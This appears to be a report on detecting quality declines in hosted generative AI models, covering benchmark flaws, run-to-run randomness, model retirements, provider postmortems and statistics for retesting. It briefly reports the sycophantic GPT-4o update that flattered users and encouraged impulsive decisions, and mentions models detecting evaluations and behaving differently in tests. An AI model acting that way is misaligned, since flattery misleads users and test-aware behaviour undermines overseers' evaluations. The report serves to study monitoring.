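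Some participants asked very basic questions. One asked, "How to detect when a model becomes stale?" Another asked whether anyone had established performance baselines.

The workshops are good evidence that practitioners find these things hard, but they can't show how often models decline and don't establish that drift is harder to detect in generative models. The only publication Rao and colleagues quote on detecting drift is the paper by Dolin and colleagues on medical AI, which describes a problem that also affects conventional models.

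### No single right answer and no fixed list of tasks

A payment is either fraudulent or legitimate, but a customer's question can have many good replies. Even code, which a program can test automatically, has this problem. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems from open-source projects that developers widely used to compare models. A solution passes if the corrected software passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the problems, each reviewed by at least six experienced engineers. In 35.5% of them, the tests required one particular implementation and rejected many solutions that worked. For example, one test required a function called `get_annotation`, although the problem description never mentioned that name.

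This makes a change in the score hard to interpret. If a new model scores lower than the old one, it may be worse, or it may solve the problems in ways that the tests don't recognise.

People also dispute the labels used for conventional models. Epic and Michigan, for example, defined sepsis differently. But once a hospital settles on a definition, software can apply it to every patient in the same way for years, whereas somebody has to judge each of an assistant's replies afresh.

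Generative models are also harder to monitor because they can be used for many different tasks. A fraud model scores every payment for the same risk, while a general assistant may have to summarise a contract, read a chart and plan a holiday. Rao and colleagues report that suitable measures depend heavily on the use, and that the lack of common measures makes it hard to build shared monitoring tools.

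Testing a sample of tasks would be enough if success on one task guaranteed success on similar ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does, using 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four that test the same skill but differ in small ways, such as names, clause order or image layout. The researchers gave each question to 18 models six times.

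When one of the 12 best models failed in a family of four questions, it usually failed on only one and answered the other three correctly on all six attempts. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question. Together, the 18 models answered that question incorrectly in 78 of 108 attempts, compared with 11 of 324 for the other three questions combined.

People may not be able to guess where such weak spots are. Across 19 types of question, models tended to do better on the types that people found harder (rank correlation −0.64). Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the results exaggerate how uneven ordinary performance is. But they do show that an operator can't assume a model will answer a question correctly just because it has correctly answered a very similar one.

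### Different answers to the same request

A conventional model normally returns the same score for the same input. If the score changes, something in the system has changed. A language model builds its answer piece by piece and usually chooses each piece partly at random, so two identical requests can produce different answers.

Users of some models could once reduce this randomness with a setting called temperature. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, removed the setting from the 21 October 2026 version of its programming interface, according to its *Model deprecations* page. Customers who use that version can't reduce the randomness, so they have to measure it.

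Kelly and colleagues calculated how likely a model is to answer a question correctly every time. If a model answers correctly on five of six attempts, its accuracy on a single try is 83%. There are 15 ways to choose four of those six attempts, and only five exclude the wrong answer, so the chance that all four are correct is 5/15, or 33%. The strictest measure requires four correct answers to each of the four questions in a family, 16 in all.

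| Model | Correct on one try | Correct on four identical tries | Correct on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on one try, but averaged only 86% on the strictest measure. Randomness accounts for only part of this gap. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six attempts, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right. Repeating an identical request barely changed the best model's accuracy, which was 97.8% on one try and 97.5% on four. However, these were short questions without tools, and a long task gives a model many more chances to act differently from one run to the next.

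Random variation in a model's answers can easily look like a decline in performance. Suppose an operator asks a question once in June and once in July, and the model has a five-in-six chance of answering correctly each time. There is a 14% chance that it will be right in June and wrong in July, even though the model hasn't changed. With 100 such questions, the two monthly scores would typically differ by about five percentage points. Asking every question ten times would reduce the typical difference to less than two points, but would cost ten times as much. Operators can therefore still monitor a model whose answers vary, but at greater expense.

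### Versions that last a year or two

Many organisations rent a model over the internet, and the provider decides when to withdraw it. The table shows how long some versions have lasted or will last, using dates from the pages where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (*Gemini deprecations*) announce withdrawals. Where a page gives no release date, the table counts from the date in the version's name.

| Version | Provider | Start | Shutdown | Months |
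|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | OpenAI | August 2024 | January 2027 (planned) | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Anthropic | March 2024 | April 2026 | 25 |
| o3 | OpenAI | April 2025 | December 2026 (planned) | 20 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | December 2026 (planned) | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 |
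| gpt-image-2 | OpenAI | April 2026 | February 2027 (planned) | 10 |
| Imagen 3, version 002 | Google | February 2025 | November 2025 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Live | Google | April 2025 | December 2025 | 8 |

The text models in this table last between one and about two and a half years, and the image and live-conversation models last less than one year. At 14 months per version, a nine-year study would have to cover about eight versions.

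A model can become unavailable even during a study of a few months. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google released on 19 May 2026, to help choose their questions that summer. Before their main evaluation started, Google began redirecting requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so they had to leave it out of the results. Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires a model, researchers lose access for "ongoing and comparative studies". It says it retires models to free capacity for new ones, but it has committed to preserving the old ones and hopes to make them publicly available again at some point.

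Teams also replace conventional models, often by retraining them. But a bank that owns its fraud model can keep the old version and run it alongside the new one on the same payments for as long as it likes. An organisation can do the same with a language model if it runs a copy on its own computers. Service lives are therefore short mainly because organisations rent the models, and providers could keep each version available for longer.

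A version with a short life also has less time to become outdated. One of the weather models that Vela and colleagues tested worked well for about a year before its accuracy fell sharply, and some rented models would have been withdrawn by then. Users instead face the risk that each replacement will cause a regression. An organisation needs to know how its service performs across a series of versions, and it can learn this only by testing the old and new versions side by side while both are available.

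Providers give customers time to test a replacement before retiring a model. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. OpenAI normally gives at least six months for its main models and three for specialised ones, though it may withdraw a preview model with as little as two weeks' notice. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both the old and new models before they switch. If customers published the results, researchers could assemble a long-run record, but Rao and colleagues found that organisations have little incentive to share such information.

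Testing tools can also disappear. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close its model evaluation service on 30 November and told customers to move to another tool.

### Tests that wear out

Even if every model version is temporary, running the same test on each one could show how performance changes over time. But it is hard to keep a public test useful. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, for example, after having three experts review each problem. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and recommended that other developers do the same.

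One reason was that results on the remaining problems reflected flaws in the test more than the models' abilities. The audit covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. It found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the full set. If no model could solve those 82 fairly, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. The research group Epoch AI had previously estimated an error rate of only 5% to 10%, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*.

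The other reason was that some of the answers were in the models' training data. The problems and their solutions are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test three models from different companies for signs of having memorized the problems. All three could reproduce the original solution or the exact wording of the problem in some cases. One of them reproduced both when given only a problem's identification number.

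Test answers that leak into training data do little harm to the monitoring of a single version. That version's training data stays the same from month to month, so a fall in its score would still be informative. The leaks matter when a new version arrives, because it may have trained on answers that were not in the old version's training data. Its score can then rise without any gain in ability, and the rise may hide a loss elsewhere. Public tests are therefore least trustworthy for comparing versions, which is the comparison that customers of short-lived models most need to make.

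Changes to the software that runs a test can also change a model's scores. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the tools and working environment it gives models during SWE-bench Verified and changed the limits on how much text they can process. The models' scores improved significantly. Epoch AI responded by retesting the most important models, but it could not have retested any that were no longer in service.

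Keeping the questions secret helps. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 questions and held back the rest. An operator can also write a private test, although it will gradually become less relevant as users' requests change. A fraud team doesn't have to write new questions, because it can test its model on each month's new payments and use later chargebacks as the answers.

### Private records

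The best evidence about an assistant's long-run performance is probably in its conversation logs, which few outsiders can see. Rao and colleagues describe several obstacles. The logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and promises to business customers may also rule out sharing. A model's developer may not know how people use it unless the company that deploys it tells them. Privacy limits can also hinder a provider's own engineers when they investigate a fault.

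Fraud records are private too, but a useful version of them is easier to publish. Solozobov, for example, could work with a public set of card transactions. A company can replace card numbers with codes and still keep the patterns that a fraud model needs. In a conversation about an illness or a divorce, however, whether the answer was good may depend on the personal details.

More research funding wouldn't remove these legal limits. It could pay for studies in which users agree to share their conversations, or for researchers to work inside a company and publish only totals, but both approaches would probably cover only a narrow selection of users.

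### What is easier with a generative model

Some features of generative models make monitoring easier. A general model may cope with input changes that would break a narrow one. If a payment form starts sending cents instead of euros, a fraud model will treat every amount as a hundred times larger than it is. A language model given "1,250 cents" has a good chance of interpreting it correctly.

*Humanity's First Exam* offers some indirect support for this. For the 12 best models, the share of questions answered correctly four times in a row differed by at most 4.5 percentage points between the original questions and their reworded variants. But Kelly and colleagues kept only originals and variants that at least one model failed, which partly explains the similarity. The variants were also small edits that the researchers wrote over a few weeks, which is very different from how a business changes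 over a year.

In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model overlooked a detail that the researchers had changed and either solved the familiar version of the puzzle or accepted a false assumption. An assistant might make the same mistake when a company changes a rule that has been widely known for years.

There is stronger evidence that people can retest a generative model on almost any task at any time. Kelly and colleagues collected 58,752 answers from 18 models and could grade each one immediately because they already knew the correct answer. A fraud team can rerun old payments through its model, but it can't invent a payment and know whether a real thief would have made it. If a company shortens the deadline for a bonus, it can write 20 questions about the new deadline, put them to its assistant that afternoon, and grade the answers right away.

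Such tests cover only what their designers think of, and they can't measure whether customers got what they needed. Rao and colleagues also cite cases in which models detected that they were being evaluated, so models may behave differently in tests than in real use.

Finally, users of generative models can describe a failure in words. A cardholder can report a strange payment but doesn't know why the model gave it a low score. Someone using an assistant can write that it promised a bonus within eight days when the rules specify ten, so the engineers know what to look for. *Humanity's First Exam* began with complaints of this kind. Kelly and colleagues collected widely shared posts from X and Reddit about simple mistakes by new models, added examples from other sources, and sorted the results into 23 skills to test.

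Complaints are better for discovering new kinds of failure than for measuring how common each kind is. People share the most absurd mistakes, and most users never give feedback. Users also can't report an error they haven't noticed, such as a plausible but wrong date.

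## What has happened when providers changed a live system?

Users' complaints have alerted providers to several drops in quality that the providers' own checks had missed. Anthropic and OpenAI have published postmortems (engineering accounts of what went wrong and why) for some of them. Readers can use each one to judge how well monitoring worked in a live service, because it gives the date of the change that lowered quality and describes what the provider saw at the time.

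### Good test results for a worse model

According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company began replacing the version of GPT-4o behind ChatGPT on 24 April 2025, when the chatbot had 500 million weekly users. The new version turned out to be sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. It also fuelled some users' anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before the launch. The company ran the new version on test questions about maths, coding, conversation and other skills, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version while OpenAI tracked their ratings, preferences and usage. These users seemed to like it. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model. Some thought its behaviour felt slightly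 off, and some worried about its tone and style, but the testing didn't explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these concerns against the favourable results and launched the update.

None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Its A/B tests use the same kind of rating, so the A/B test probably overrated the update. A larger trial might only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision.

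In its early assessment, OpenAI attributed the problem to the combined effect of several changes in the update, including the new training signal from ratings and better use of memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they seem to have weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. That night, to reduce the worst effects, it edited the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The problem was probably easier to notice than a fault that only some users encounter, because the update had reached everyone who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT.

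### Faults in a small share of requests

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers three faults that affected its Claude models in August and September 2025. All three were in the servers and software that run the models.

The first began on 5 August, when some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model started going to the wrong servers. Anthropic had configured those servers for an upcoming feature that would let the model process up to a million tokens at once (a token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one). At first, the error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made the error much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

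A fault like this is hard to detect from an average. Suppose that the right servers solve 80% of coding tasks and the wrong ones solve 60%. These two rates are invented, since Anthropic hasn't published how much worse the answers were. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall success rate falls from 80% to 79.8%, and detecting a drop that small takes an enormous number of test tasks. If 16% do, the overall rate is still 76.8%.

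A fault can affect some users much more than the average suggests. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have follow-up requests sent there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. Even a low error rate can produce a share that large. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted at random, someone who sent 45 requests would have about a 30% chance of at least one being misrouted.

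Anthropic introduced the second fault, a server misconfiguration, on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer could contain a Thai word, or a program could contain an obvious syntax error. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The third fault was harder to find. Before a language model picks each token, it has to find the most likely candidates. Doing this exactly used to be slow, so Anthropic used a faster method called approximate top-k. This method could make mistakes about the least likely candidates, where they should hardly matter. But a bug in the compiler, the software that translates code into instructions for the chips, sometimes caused it to drop the most probable token.

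An earlier workaround had concealed this bug. Anthropic added it in December 2024, after noticing that its system occasionally lost the most probable token when the randomness setting was zero. In late August 2025, its engineers fixed what they believed was the underlying cause and removed the workaround, which exposed the bug. The bug appeared only for certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together. It could also come and go depending on which operations had run just before, or whether an engineer had turned on debugging tools. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, so an engineer who repeated a user's failed request might well have seen a good answer.

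Anthropic's usual checks included standard benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks by engineers and an initial release to a small "canary" group. Anthropic says its evaluations didn't capture the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a coding test checks only whether the finished program works, an error the model makes and then corrects won't lower the score, but it will still annoy a user who sees it. The evaluations were also noisy, so a small decline could look like random variation.

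Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the search. They limit how and when engineers can read conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback. The rules protect users, but they prevented engineers from examining the bad answers they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs. By contrast, a fraud team can usually look up any payment its model scored.

### Several changes at once

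The three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms. Customers who used Claude through Amazon's cloud service were much less likely to encounter the routing error, which peaked there at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and the other two faults didn't affect them. The complaints looked to Anthropic like random, inconsistent degradation.

Finding one cause may have made the others harder to see. *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, by the software developer Willison, quotes an early notice in which Anthropic attributed 56.5 hours of worse answers from Opus 4.1 to a single software rollout. Anthropic had by then reversed the rollout for that model. The period matches the second fault, which continued to affect Sonnet 4 for another five days. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them to that day's traffic change, which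 had seemed routine.

Six months later, changes overlapped again, this time in the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from March and April 2026 to three changes in Claude Code and related products. The changes didn't affect the programming interface (API), through which other companies use the models. A customer who reran a fixed test set through the API would therefore have found nothing wrong, while colleagues using Claude Code got worse results from the same model.

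Anthropic made the first change knowingly. On 4 March, it lowered Claude Code's default "reasoning effort", a setting for how long the model works on a problem before it answers, from high to medium, because some users had been waiting so long that the program appeared to have frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent answers and much shorter waits for most tasks, which Anthropic considered a good trade-off. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, so the setting they used was a poor measure of how satisfied they were. Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April.

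The second change, on 26 March, was meant to make resuming an old session cheaper. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation for use in later steps. The new version was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Instead, it kept deleting reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and it became forgetful and repetitive.

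Losing that record can have a large effect. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), a model's score on a set of puzzle games roughly tripled when the company kept the model's earlier reasoning and turned on compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary. Because the two settings changed together, the result doesn't isolate the value of the reasoning, but it shows how much a model's performance can depend on the software around it.

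Anthropic's deletion fault got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by the company's own staff. Most tests would never trigger it because they don't leave a session idle for an hour and then resume it. Two unrelated experiments also made the fault difficult to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other, a change to how the program displayed reasoning, happened to suppress the fault in most sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause and released the fix on 10 April.

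On 16 April, Anthropic released a new model, Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length. To shorten its output, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had found no regression. During the investigation, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor, and Anthropic removed the limit on 20 April. It hasn't said whether the 3% means percentage points or a share of the original score.

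These dates help explain why the complaints were confusing. From 26 March to 7 April, a Claude Code user could be affected by lower effort, lost reasoning or both. Restoring the old effort setting on 7 April did not help users who were losing reasoning. The word limit then took effect on the same day as a new model, so a simple comparison of Opus 4.6 in early April with Opus 4.7 in its first four days would have mixed up the effects of the two changes.

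At least one outsider did find measurable signs of trouble. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. The audit found that Claude had shifted over time from researching a problem first towards editing files straight away. These symptoms fit Anthropic's explanation, although the postmortem doesn't confirm every claim in the audit. Laurenzo had a large collection of traces from real work, which most public benchmarks lack.

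### Complaints without a single cause

Complaints can also increase without a single large fault behind them. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports on an investigation by the team behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the weeks around the launch of a new model in September 2025, more and more people said publicly that Codex was getting worse. The team saw no immediate evidence of this in its own use of Codex or in its main product figures.

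The provider assigned a group of engineers to spend a week thinking of possible causes and testing them one by one. They found no large problem that would explain a steady decline, but found several small ones. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and the team removed it. More sessions were using compaction, and tests confirmed that performance fell each time a session was compacted. A bug in how the system restricted the model's choice of tokens made some answers switch language mid-sentence, affecting fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

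The engineers also ruled out some possible causes. For example, they compared the exact input that the model received across months of software versions and found two extra line breaks around the description of its tools, but these didn't affect performance. Changes to the system prompt over the previous two months hadn't caused a regression either.

The team improved Codex's feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had processed it. They were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. This kind of link would have helped Anthropic, which had no clear way to connect complaints to its recent changes.

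### Notices without explanations

Some later incidents have left much less evidence. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that it was investigating reports that GPT-5.5 was performing worse for some users. The outage tracker Pingoru copied the status notices in *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026), which shows that OpenAI applied a fix about eight hours later. According to Editor J's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, the head of Codex wrote that two issues could explain roughly 48 hours of worse performance, but OpenAI published no formal postmortem. Pingoru lists the incident as starting and ending in the same minute on 17 May, so anyone compiling statistics from such records could record its duration as zero.

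In October 2026, OpenAI posted two notices about a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol. Pingoru's *Degraded performance in GPT-6.1 Sol Work mode* (2026) records the first, posted on 13 October, which concerned Codex and ChatGPT's Work mode. The second, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), appeared on 27 October and listed three parts of the API. In the opening notices, OpenAI didn't give the cause, the share of requests affected, or whether "degraded performance" meant slow answers or wrong ones. It doesn't appear to have published an explanation of the 27 October incident.

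A customer whose software had used GPT-6.1 Sol that morning would need to know which answers to recheck, and the notice didn't help identify them. OpenAI sometimes explains incidents in more detail on its status page. After one failure that caused delays, rejected requests and login problems, it explained that a configuration change had made an internal service open too many connections to a shared system. Such failures are easier to document because software can count the rejected requests.

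### Detection and repair

For each change with a known or approximate start date, the table shows how many days passed before the provider reversed it or released its main fix.

| Change | Share affected | Internal checks | Who noticed | Days to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Everyone using GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Good test and trial results, some uneasy expert testers | OpenAI, from user feedback and internal signals | 5 |
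| Claude routing error, August 2025 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, rising to 16% in the worst hour | No clear signal | Users | 30 |
| Claude nonsense tokens, August 2025 | Not published | No clear signal | Users, then Anthropic's investigation | 3 for Opus, 8 for Sonnet 4 |
| Claude top-k bug, August 2025 | Not published | No clear signal before release | Anthropic for Haiku 3.5, users for Opus 3 | 9–10 for Haiku 3.5, 17–18 for Opus 3 |
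| Claude Code's lower effort, March 2026 | Most users kept the new default | Slightly lower intelligence, which Anthropic accepted | Users | 34 |
| Claude Code's lost reasoning, March 2026 | Sessions resumed after an hour (share not published) | Passed all reviews and tests | Users | 15 |
| Claude Code's word limit, April 2026 | Not published | No regression at first, then a 3% drop in a broader test | Users, then Anthropic's investigation | 4 |
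| GPT-5.5 in Codex, May 2026 | "Some users" | Not published | Users | About 2 |

The top-k bug has ranges because Anthropic's account gives both 25 and 26 August as the date of the change. For the routing error, 30 days is the time to the first fix. Anthropic finished extending that fix to all its own platforms and Google's cloud service on 16 September, 42 days after the error began, and was still working on Amazon's.

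These totals combine the time a provider takes to notice a problem with the time it takes to repair it. Users began complaining about Claude in early August 2025, but Anthropic didn't start investigating until late August, so most of the 30 days passed before anyone was looking for the routing error. With GPT-4o, OpenAI took about three days to recognise the problem, a few hours to reduce it and less than two more days to remove it. If the 48-hour estimate for GPT-5.5 is right, about 40 of those hours passed before OpenAI's first notice.

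Anthropic knew what it had changed when it lowered reasoning effort, and it heard complaints soon afterwards, so it spent almost all of the 34 days of lower effort deciding whether the complaints justified a return to longer waits. Counting that time as detection delay would make the monitoring look worse than it was. InfoQ also makes it look worse by listing this change among those that Anthropic's internal tests failed to catch.

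A provider can usually reverse a change within a day or two once it knows which change to reverse. It takes longer to recognise that complaints reflect a real fault and to find the cause. Anthropic found the early reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and it had the same difficulty in March 2026. Its caution was understandable. Willison writes that complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded, and he considered the August 2025 case notable because the fault was real.

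A fraud team wouldn't necessarily find such a fault faster, since it has to wait for chargebacks. But it could later work out how much fraud the model had missed on each server, and so what the fault had cost. Anthropic has published how many requests went to the wrong servers, but not how many of the answers were worse as a result. To count those, it would need people or software to judge the answers, and its privacy rules restrict who can read them.

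### Would the promised remedies have worked?

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on its production systems, which serve customers. Such tests can reveal faults that don't exist in a laboratory copy, including routing errors, but they still have difficulty detecting faults that affect a small share of traffic. Suppose Anthropic had sent 500 random coding tasks a day through the same routing as its customers' requests, with the invented success rates of 80% and 60%. Even without a fault, the number of failures would typically vary by about nine from day to day. While 0.8% of requests were misrouted, about four tasks a day would have reached the wrong servers, causing less than one extra failure. At the 16% peak, there would have been about 16 extra failures a day.

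Testing each group of servers separately would be much more powerful. If all 500 tasks went to the wrong servers, there would be about 100 extra failures, too many to attribute to chance. The Codex team tested each type of hardware separately and found that the older machines performed slightly worse. But it is hard to know which groups to compare. To catch its routing error, Anthropic would have had to send short requests to servers intended for very long ones, and it had little reason to do so before the error occurred.

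Anthropic now promises gradual rollouts and "soak periods" for changes that might make the model less intelligent. In a soak period, a change runs for a while before the rollout continues. In a gradual rollout, a provider gives a change to a small share of users first and compares them with everyone else. Both groups use the service on the same days, so a holiday or a wave of bad publicity affects both. If Anthropic had given the version that lost reasoning to a random tenth of its users, and complaints had risen mainly in that tenth, it would have known which change to examine. The comparison can still work when changes overlap, if the provider assigns each one at random and records who received it.

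But a provider can learn from a rollout only what it measures. OpenAI tried its GPT-4o update on a small group first, and the results encouraged it to go ahead. Anthropic also used canary groups before its 2025 faults. And the promise covers only changes that engineers recognise as risky. The 29 August traffic change seemed routine, and deleting old reasoning was supposed to save money without affecting active sessions.

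Removing one prompt line at a time, which engineers call ablation, has the best record of these remedies, since it helped to identify the word limit within days. Anthropic now does this routinely and runs a broad set of tests for each model whenever the system prompt changes. The method works less well when lines interact. If either of two lines is enough to make answers too short, removing either one alone changes nothing, and an engineer might conclude that both are harmless. Testing pairs would solve this but would take many more tests, because a prompt of 20 lines has 190 pairs. Interactions are a realistic concern, since Anthropic says the word limit caused harm in combination with other prompt changes.

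Both companies also decided to have more of their staff use the same version as customers. This would have removed some of the differences that kept Anthropic from noticing the lost reasoning, though employees may rarely use the product the way customers do. In the 2025 investigation, OpenAI moved all its employees to the public setup. It also removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn parts of the software on or off for some users, leaving fewer combinations of settings in which a fault could go unnoticed.

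OpenAI's main remedy for sycophancy was to test for it before each launch. It also promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good. That rule could have stopped the April update, but its value depends on how often expert testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be harmless. OpenAI hasn't published this false alarm rate, so nobody outside the company can estimate it.

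The 2026 changes partly tested Anthropic's earlier promises. Users again noticed the problems first, six months after the company said it would improve its evaluations. But the faults were in a different place, and Anthropic says it could immediately confirm that the API and servers were working properly. It had struggled to do that in August 2025.

### Which cases become public

These incidents are a selected sample. Both companies wrote their detailed accounts after many users had complained, and Anthropic says it doesn't usually share this much technical detail. If a provider's tests catch a fault before release, or engineers reverse it within an hour, the public will probably never hear of it. The absence of such cases makes internal monitoring look worse than it is. The sample also leaves out faults that neither users nor providers noticed, which would make monitoring look worse if they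 could be counted. Nobody can calculate from these accounts how often changes cause regressions or what share of regressions providers catch.

Most of the details also come from the companies responsible, including the dates the problems ended. InfoQ reports that one Reddit user found brevity instructions still in Claude Code's prompt after Anthropic said it had removed the word limit. The user quotes the words "short and concise", which differ from the line Anthropic described, so this may have been another instruction that was there all along. Outsiders can check such claims when they can see the prompt, but they can't inspect a provider's routing or chips.

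## Can customers tell whether a hosted model has changed?

Customers can't inspect the servers behind a model they rent, but they can send it the same requests at different times and compare the answers. This can reveal very small changes for a few dollars a year or less. It is much harder to tell whether a change has made the model worse, and an early study of GPT-4 shows why.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

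Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* In one test, they asked both versions whether numbers such as 17077 were prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reports that, in the first edition of the study, the March version answered correctly for 97.6% of 500 numbers and the June version for only 2.4%.

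All 500 numbers were prime, however. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor gave both versions 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that neither version could tell whether a number was prime and that only the default answer had changed.

Chen and colleagues later ran a larger test with 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, because the June version answered "composite" 98.7% of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out composites with a factor below 30, but Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of those are even or end in 5. A program that called these composite and everything else prime would score about 84%,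 so the March score doesn't necessarily show skill.

This match doesn't prove that GPT-4 worked that way. But in the March answers that Chen and colleagues published, GPT-4 correctly identified 16450 as even and 9175 as divisible by 5, and wrongly ruled out 3 as a factor of 4323.

The choice of numbers can determine which version looks better. Of the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, 11% are prime. The simple program would score 71% on numbers picked at random from that range, while a program that always answered "composite" would score 89%.

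Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability (what it can do) from its behaviour (what it does in response to a particular prompt). GPT-4's behaviour had clearly changed. In March it wrote out its reasoning in 638 characters on average, but by June it ignored the instruction to think step by step and answered in about four characters. To show that it had lost an ability, someone would have to try a range of prompts and fail to get the old results back. Chen and colleagues tried only one alternative prompt, leaving out the instruction to reason, and the June version scored 51.0%.

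Narayanan and Kapoor thought a loss of ability was unlikely. They argued that a model gets its abilities from a long and expensive first stage of training that the provider doesn't repeat, while regular fine-tuning (cheaper training on a smaller set of examples) mostly alters behaviour. Their argument is based on how companies trained models in 2023, and nobody tested it on this case.

The distinction helps a customer choose a remedy, but either kind of change can break a product. The June version of GPT-4 also tended to add text around the code it wrote, so the output no longer ran without editing. Software that ran the output directly would have failed, even if the code itself was as good as before. A few lines of software to remove the extra text might have fixed the problem.

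### Rerunning a fixed test set

The most direct check is to rerun a fixed test set with the same settings and compare each result with one stored when the service was working well. This measures quality on those tasks, but detecting a small decline requires many tasks.

Suppose a model's success rate falls from 60% to 57%. If the customer uses a fresh random sample of tasks each time, the number needed in each sample is roughly

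n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. The answer is about 4,200 tasks in each sample. Most of these are needed because one sample may happen to contain harder tasks than the other.

Rerunning the same tasks removes that problem. Only the tasks whose results flip, from right to wrong or from wrong to right, then provide evidence of a change. If f is the share of tasks that flip and d is the change in the success rate, the number needed is roughly

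n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × f / d²

If 10% of results flip, this gives about 870 tasks. About 87 of them flip, 56 or 57 from right to wrong and 30 or 31 from wrong to right, a gap of about 26. If the model hadn't changed, the 87 flips would split roughly evenly, with a typical gap of about nine.

Flips also occur when the model hasn't changed, because its answers vary from run to run. If a model has a chance p of solving a task on each run, two runs give different results with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% for a task it solves half the time. If one task in five is like this and the rest always give the same result, an average of 10% of results will flip between two runs of an unchanged model. The total number of flips is therefore no evidence of decline, and the customer has to check whether more tasks go from solved to unsolved than the reverse.

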